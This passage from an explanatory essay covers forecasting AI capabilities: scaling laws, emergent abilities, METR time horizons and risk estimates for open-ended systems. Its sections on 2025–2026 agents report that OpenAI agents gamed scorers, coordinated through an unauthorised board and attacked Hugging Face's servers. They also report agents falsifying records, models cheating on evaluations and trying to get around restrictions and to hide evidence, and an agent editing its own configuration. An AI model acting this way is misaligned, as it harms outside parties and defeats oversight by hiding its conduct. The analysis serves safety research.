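Ganguli and colleagues also argue that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models. A scaling law lets a developer calculate how much it will cost to reach a lower loss and, if a product improves as the loss falls, estimate how much the product will earn. This "de-risks" the investment, so the developer has a reason to go ahead even without knowing which abilities the model will have. Scientific interest and prestige add to the incentive. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in several countries announced a burst of models of similar size. The timing fits this argument, but competition with OpenAI could explain it equally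 well.

If the argument is correct, a reliable forecast of a model's loss can make a harmful ability appear sooner, because developers decide to train the next model on the basis of that forecast. Forecasts cannot affect the fossil record or the evolution of Lenski's bacteria in this way.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called these abrupt skills emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. Nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores, because performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. They listed dozens of examples, including answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words. They also acknowledged that the threshold for an ability can differ between models. Three-digit addition appeared at about 2 × 10²² operations in GPT-3, but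 at about 10²³ in Google's LaMDA.

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how a flat performance curve can mislead people. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute.

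In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the score counts only answers that are right throughout. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer of $L$ tokens is $p^L$. For ten tokens:

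| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden improvement. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with 60 per cent accuracy per token has a 55 per cent chance of getting all 100 questions on a test wrong, and a researcher might conclude that it lacks the ability.

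Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed for it appeared under two scores, exact match and a score that gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. With two options, a rise in that probability from 49 to 51 per cent turns a complete failure into a complete success. The jumps that LaMDA had shown under the second score disappeared under the Brier score,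 which uses the probabilities themselves and would barely change in that example.

The multiple-choice result is important because Wei and colleagues had called scoring an incomplete explanation. One of their reasons was that abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Another of their objections is harder to answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but they could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would rise.

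A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if they can convert it into the result that matters, and the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecast of 90 per cent accuracy per token could be wrong by 3 percentage points in either direction, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer could be anywhere from 25 to 48 per cent. The steep curve for whole answers may also be the relevant one for safety, since a harmful plan that needs ten correct steps fails if one of them is wrong.

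Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones were mirages. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities, but his paper doesn't support that much reassurance. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

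### Predicting the jumps from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues tested whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the differences between models, and the first, a rough measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. They then used the three combinations, $S_1$ to $S_3$, to predict accuracy on a harder task:

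$$\text{accuracy}\approx\sigma(\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+\alpha),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises steeply and levels off near 1. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models trained with more. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to locate the steep part of the curve. With the same approach, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models that performed much worse.

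They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next generation of models appeared. That September they checked the curves against 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than the first test of the power law for Lenski's bacteria, in which the researchers chose the curve after seeing the later data.

The method gives limited advance notice because it relies on the new model's own scores on easier benchmarks. A forecaster must either wait until the model exists or estimate those scores from its planned compute. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute alone as the input, the forecasts were much worse, probably because some model families gain more ability from the same compute than others.

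### Forecasts of benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Later studies covered more tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably with loss on only 18 of them. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices.

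Their 39 per cent is the share of tasks that fit one simple kind of curve. They count a sudden S-shaped rise as unpredictable because it is hard to extrapolate, but accept that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success at Apple with a formula that predicts accuracy $Q$ directly from training compute $C$:

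$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust $Q$ so that guessing scores zero. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, it replaces $Q$ with its square root. An accuracy of 1 per cent would then rise successively to 10, 32, 56 and 75 per cent, so the formula allows for slow progress, a rapid rise and a levelling-off.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13 per cent of the actual score because the models solved few of the problems.

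Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their forecasts therefore apply to abilities that have already begun to show. This choice and a consistent training recipe probably explain much of why their results differ from those of Lourie and colleagues.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked on a forecaster that does not assume any particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. The network uses a model's accuracy during the first 20 per cent of a new run, together with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, to predict its accuracy for the rest of the run. The average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave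 that curve the true later values of the loss. The network's 80 per cent intervals contained the actual result 78 per cent of the time.

If a run lasted 100 days at a steady pace, such a forecast could arrive on day 20, giving the developer up to 80 days' notice of the final scores and time to stop or change the run. But the test runs used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on the largest commercial models is unknown. The S-shaped curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

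General-purpose language models seem to be poor at this kind of forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the early part of score curves from eight sources. None did better overall than repeating the last observed score. On flat stretches they forecast gains that did not occur, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run raised its error by 27 per cent.

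Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the best score that any developer is likely to achieve with a given amount of compute. They used models from one period to estimate a boundary that 98 per cent of models should fall below, then tested it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, no more than 4 per cent of the new models exceeded the boundary, compared with the intended 2 per cent. On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, so forecasts based on earlier models were too low.

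Zhang and colleagues tested their boundaries only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. The results show how well a forecast holds up after training methods have improved for a few months, but not whether it would hold for a model larger than any before it. A boundary that ignored compute had an average coverage error of only 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for their curve.

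A forecaster can also look inside the network for early signs of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined saved versions of small public models called Pythia. These models suddenly learned to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. In all five sets of saved versions, a component that attends to the previous token strengthened at least one saved version before the ability appeared. This was an early signal of a specific ability, but it was available only because earlier research had shown how models perform this kind of copying. The five sets shared the same key training settings, so their agreement is weak evidence that the signal would predict the timing in a different kind of run.

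Policymakers need forecasts of more than benchmark scores. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which follows from a mandate by world leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, starts from the uncertainty about AI progress. It uses work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present scenarios and forecasts for a range of potential outcomes. This approach is suited to planning for several kinds of future, which is a different task from predicting one model's score to within 2 points.

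### Abilities without a test

All these benchmark forecasts require a written task and a way to score it. Hu and colleagues' network can forecast performance on tasks absent from its training data, but it still needs the new model's early scores on those tasks. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, also depend on a chosen set of tasks. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that language models can perform.

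Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. They described people arrested in Florida and asked models to predict who would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, an algorithm designed for this purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

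Accuracy on this task rose with model size, so a researcher who had tested the smaller models could have predicted the ability. But nobody had an accuracy curve to extrapolate until Ganguli and colleagues thought of the test. The loss would not have helped, because it was falling smoothly regardless of this ability.

Once someone writes a test, researchers can often reconstruct the missing history within days by running the test on older models, if those still exist. Lenski's group could similarly return to its frozen samples to look for citrate users. Tests that current models fail are also useful. Wei and colleagues considered such tasks prime candidates for future emergence, and they counted dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. A developer could retest each new model on any dangerous tasks among these, much as one could retest POET's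 agents on a terrain kept outside the system.

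## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: task-length trends and unforeseen conduct

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, combines results on many software tasks into a single number called the time horizon. It has tracked this number across models released since 2019. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's servers. Both the trend and the attack are well documented, so we can check how much the trend could have helped predict the attack.

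### How METR estimates a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs an AI agent about six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, a method that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is

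$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon, because $p(h)=\tfrac12$. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is then half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same horizon could therefore succeed at quite different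 tasks.

### From seven months to about four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. It noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and later estimates are close to four months.

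Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 3.4 hours if it doubled every 207 days, to 8 hours if it doubled every four months, and to 17 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the time between doublings. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had recruited better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

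A tenfold increase in task length may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons may therefore have required less improvement in the models than the same proportional growth would now.

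### Forecasts that were too low

On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range from about 15 to 40. The record then was about 5 hours, and the older trend implied slightly less than 20 by December. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had good reason to revise it, but METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

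*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts, accomplished forecasters and members of the public, conducted between 20 April and 11 May. Respondents were asked to forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the forecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

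If task length had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the expert panel predicted. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 6.4 hours. The panel's forecasts therefore look like an extrapolation of the seven-month trend, although many panellists may have reached them in other ways.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a similar horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at 80 per cent reliability and with a fixed limit on how much text a model can process. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction"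 and that it is unclear whether the two models are part of a new trend or an isolated jump.

The February estimate had looked stable because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model, but this shows only that no one past model determined the result. The revision also made a large difference for planning. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 27 months at the November rate and 16 at the February rate, so within three months the expected date became almost a year earlier.

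Other forecasters made similar revisions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new horizon data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that several models in a row exceeded its author's expectations.

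### Updates from November 2026

A trend in AI can change speed partly because developers use AI to build the next model. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure this effect. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on the company's own index (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

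Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Its new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but that models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

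Progress also looks slower in companies' everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete well over half of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what agents can do on real research.

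The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and judge success differently. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Still, forecasts can be too low for the benchmark and too high for the work people want to predict.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its systems.

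An oversight in the benchmark left many of the agents with impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try risky experiments, which could ruin those agents' own chances of success but gave the rest of the group useful information.

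Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents already knew how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Someone who knew exactly how the scoring worked might therefore have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop, and could have predicted the attack only by also predicting that the agents would be wrong about the scorer.

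The agents recognised in their logged reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had also falsified small parts of those records.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 long records, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also published its own report in August, but checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope. There is good evidence for the number of agents and for the fact that they coordinated, but their motive is inferred from what they wrote in their reasoning and on the board.

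### Fixed tasks and open-ended methods

These agents were only partly an open-ended system. Each had an assigned task, a limited budget and a fixed language model, and nobody asked them to invent new goals. Like the open-ended programs described earlier, the message board preserved discoveries for later agents to build on, much like an archive, and let agents set one another new problems. But the main activity lasted only a few days, too short a time to show whether the group would have kept finding new things.

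The incident is therefore better evidence about unexpected ways of pursuing a fixed goal than about systems that choose their own goals. It also differs from Lenski's experiment and POET, where the aggregate trend and the discovery came from the same system. METR's trend covers successive models from competing companies, each tested on assigned tasks, and METR publishes it only for public models. The trend did not signal the attack partly because it did not include the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

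### What people had foreseen

METR had reported cheating by AI agents long before July 2026. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that had detected many cases of cheating. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. A forecast that some agents would try to cheat on a large, difficult evaluation was therefore almost certain to be right.

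The closest warning came on 26 June, less than two weeks before the ExploitGym runs began. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved, had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which a model tried to get around restrictions or to instruct another copy to hide evidence of misconduct. These reports covered deception, acting outside permitted limits and simple cooperation between agents.

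None of these documents predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack an outside company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. That is a reasonable argument about detection, but detection prevents harm only if someone acts in time. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

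Nobody has yet established whether this conduct developed gradually. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to ask whether it had emerged suddenly in training, but the August investigation did not cover how it arose. A developer could perhaps have measured gradual growth and projected the trend, but if the conduct appeared suddenly, earlier measurements might have shown very little sign of it.

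### How cheating spoils the measurement

The same kind of conduct also made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon unusable. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon without those runs and with them counted as successes. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a similar problem that arose with GPT-5.4 in April.

| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating left out | Cheating counted as success |
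|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | not reported | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

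If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest and highest estimates, 11.3 and 270 hours, equals about 18 months of progress. The gap for GPT-5.4 equaled about five months. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which could suggest that progress had stalled since February. The highest estimate would suggest a very large leap.

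METR instead had to judge the model's ability from other scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend, and it concluded that the model was not far beyond its predecessors. This was probably the best available estimate, but the trend could not show whether the model had departed from it. METR had stronger evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which matched the trend and supported its judgement that the model was a low-risk improvement.

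The growing gap between the scores may be a more useful warning than the horizon itself, since it reflects how much a model's apparent success depends on cheating. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and METR notes that the wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats. METR also warned in June that if later models appeared to misbehave much less often, they might have learned to avoid detection.

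### How much lead time there was

The capability trends gave defenders some useful warning. AISI's cyber estimates showed that agents were rapidly improving at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the institute advised organisations to invest in basic security straight away. A company could follow this advice without knowing who or what would attack it.

The trends gave OpenAI no reason to expect an attack specifically in July. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown by only about 7 per cent in the 12 days between the publication of METR's June evaluation and the start of the ExploitGym runs, so capability was almost the same on both dates. METR's horizon also measures agents working alone, whereas Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself. The attack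 seems to have affected OpenAI's priorities more than the earlier trend did. The company says that its research effort on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, and that this growth accelerated significantly after its response to the incident.

The agents' conduct gave a more specific signal. The unauthorised boards in training appeared about two months before the attack. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that agents later used to communicate on 26 June, 15 days before the attack. The main message board opened on the evening of 8 July, leaving more than two days to stop the runs before the attack began early on 11 July.

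Counting the messages between agents would have been enough to raise the alarm. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, so the expected count was zero, but within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

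## What warning an aggregate forecast can give

An alarm is easy to set when the normal count is zero, as it was for messages between OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But most open-ended systems produce new things all the time, so an observer has to work out how much output is normal and what a given amount implies about danger. Researchers who write about the safety of these systems disagree about how far this is possible.

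### Regularities and forked runs

Ecoffet and colleagues are the most open to aggregate forecasts, although they start with reasons for doubt. The designer of an open-ended search chooses incentives and an environment instead of a product, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy. Small changes in those conditions can have large effects much later. For example, people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, and the toads did severe ecological damage without solving it. But breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so evolution does respond predictably to some kinds of pressure. Ecoffet and colleagues think open-ended search may also have "higher-level regularities" that a designer could predict and exploit.

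Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to have found any, but they propose experiments to look for them. In one, researchers run a search for a fixed time, copy its entire state several times, and continue each copy with different random numbers. The copies share a history up to that point, so any differences between them come from later chance events. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend doing this in systems where little is at stake, before anyone builds one that could do serious harm.

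Forking a system could test an aggregate forecast and a class-level forecast at the same time. Suppose researchers make 20 copies and run each for a month. Every copy produces between 580 and 620 new items, so the total is easy to forecast. A feared skill appears in 12 of the 20, so the researchers could estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that it will appear in the original within a month, with a 95 per cent interval from 36 to 81. If the skill appeared in none of the copies, the chance could still be as high as 14 per cent. Forks from several dates would show when the chance began to rise, as replays of Lenski's frozen bacteria did for citrate use.

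The result is a warning only if the copies run ahead of the original, for example while the original is paused, and the lead time is how far ahead they get. This could be expensive. Twenty full-length copies of an Enhanced POET run would need 15,000 processor cores for about 12 days. If a system interacts with people or the internet, researchers also can't copy those surroundings. And a copy reveals a dangerous skill by developing it, so the copies need to be securely isolated. How to search for desirable things without ever trying a catastrophic one is a closely related problem, which Ecoffet and colleagues treat as unsolved.

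### A safety certificate that stops being valid

Sheth and colleagues consider unpredictability part of what makes a system open-ended. They argue that a developer can't establish the safety of such a system once and for all, and they express this in a formula. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that an artifact $A$ does, and let $M_t$ be the observer's predictive model at time $t$. The estimated risk of a later artifact is

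$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t].$$

The artifact counts as acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than some threshold $\epsilon$. The safety certificate fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and in January an observer estimates a risk of 0.002 for February's artifact and 0.03 for December's. Only February's artifact passes, so a developer would be wrong to rely on that result for the whole year.

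However, both estimates in the formula come from the same observer at the same time. An observer who can calculate 0.03 in January has eleven months' warning. The formula therefore describes a certificate that someone has extended too far, and it assumes that the observer can forecast risk. It is more worrying if the observer also estimates 0.002 for December and is wrong. To describe that case, the formula would have to compare the January estimate with the harm that December's artifact actually does.

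Novelty does not guarantee that a certificate will fail. It is defined by how hard artifacts are to predict, so a program that composed endlessly surprising melodies could satisfy the definition without ever hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula, about alignment with human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Certificate failure does not follow from them alone either.

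Their argument also allows aggregate forecasts, because it concerns particular artifacts and not how many there will be. The expected total harm is the sum of the individual risks $R_t$, even if the artifacts depend on one another. But the argument casts doubt on the accuracy of that total, because every term relies on what the observer knows now, and that knowledge is a poorer guide to later artifacts.

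An observer could also treat each month's total as the artifact. The system would then be open-ended with respect to totals only if the totals kept getting harder to predict. Researchers can determine whether they do by measuring them, and the curves for Lenski's bacteria and the US patents suggest that some totals stay predictable for a long time.

Sheth and colleagues suggest using specialised systems to extrapolate where a search may go and what risks may follow, so that people can intervene early. They also suggest a "complexity budget" that limits how much each artifact may differ from the one before. The limit should keep a risk estimate valid for longer, but it would also slow the search. They argue that speed, novelty and safety inevitably trade off against one another.

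An AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. If the owner expected no edits to that file, counting edits would have revealed the change on the first night, without any forecast.

Hughes and colleagues expect some failures to be unavoidable, and want the combined system of people and AI to solve them as they arise and become stronger as a result. They also want open-ended systems to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. This plan is reasonable for harms that people can recover from, but if the first failure is irreversible, they have no opportunity to learn from it. For recoverable harms, an aggregate forecast would help the developer plan for enough reviewers. If a system will produce 600 items next month and each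 takes two hours to review, the developer needs 1,200 hours of reviewing, or about eight full-time staff.

### Predicting safety instead of behaviour

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research programme to predict "validity indicators", such as whether an output will be correct or safe, without predicting the output itself. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may want surprising wording, but still wants to know beforehand that the speech won't be offensive.

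The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with the same expected success rate of 62.5 per cent. One has trouble mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, while two have no obvious pattern to their failures. Passengers can avoid the bad journeys only if their car fails in a recognisable pattern. A system's "validity envelope" is the set of conditions in which a predictor expects it to work well enough.

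The programme defines unpredictability relative to whoever is making the forecast, as Hughes and colleagues do with open-endedness. In a simplified form,

$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p,v)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}_b$ is a set of predictors that a forecaster can afford with budget $b$, $v$ is what actually happens, and $S$ penalises bad predictions. A larger budget may reveal a pattern that a simpler predictor missed. Some uncertainty remains whatever the budget. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, even a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21.

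In one experiment the paper describes, researchers used GPT-3 models to reformat data and trained a small separate model to predict which tasks the GPT-3 models would get wrong. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Such predictions give a useful warning about individual cases before the system acts.

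But the predictor learned from past tasks, and an open-ended system keeps moving away from them, so the envelope is probably most useful as a boundary. The developer would let the system act freely where the predictor has a good record and require a review everywhere else. The paper points out that predictability alone is not enough, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

### From a count to a risk

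The expected number of hazardous items is the number of new items, $N$, multiplied by the hazardous share, $q$. Suppose reviewers have checked 3,000 earlier items at random and found no hazards, and the system is about to produce $N=20{,}000$ more. If the true share were $q$, the chance of finding no hazards in the review would be $(1-q)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $q\approx0.001$, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The expected number of hazardous items in the next 20,000 could therefore be as high as about 20.

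The upper limit on the expected number of hazards is about $3N/n$, where $N$ is the number of items the system is about to produce and $n$ is the number checked without finding a hazard. To bring the limit down to one, the reviewers would have to check 60,000 items, three times as many as the system is about to produce. If each check detects only half of the hazards, the limit for 3,000 checks doubles to 40.

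The forecast of the total, $N$, contributes little to the uncertainty. A 10 per cent error in $N$ would change the limit from 20 to 18 or 22, whereas a fivefold error in the hazardous share would change it to 100. A developer who already has a good forecast of $N$ should therefore put any extra effort into estimating the share, even though the forecast of $N$ is easier to improve.

The calculation assumes that later items resemble the ones the reviewers checked. Suppose 5,000 of the next 20,000 items belong to kinds that did not exist when the reviewers made their checks. For the other 15,000, the upper limit is 15 hazardous items. The checks provide no limit for the 5,000 new ones, because the sample included nothing of those kinds, so in principle all of them could be hazardous.

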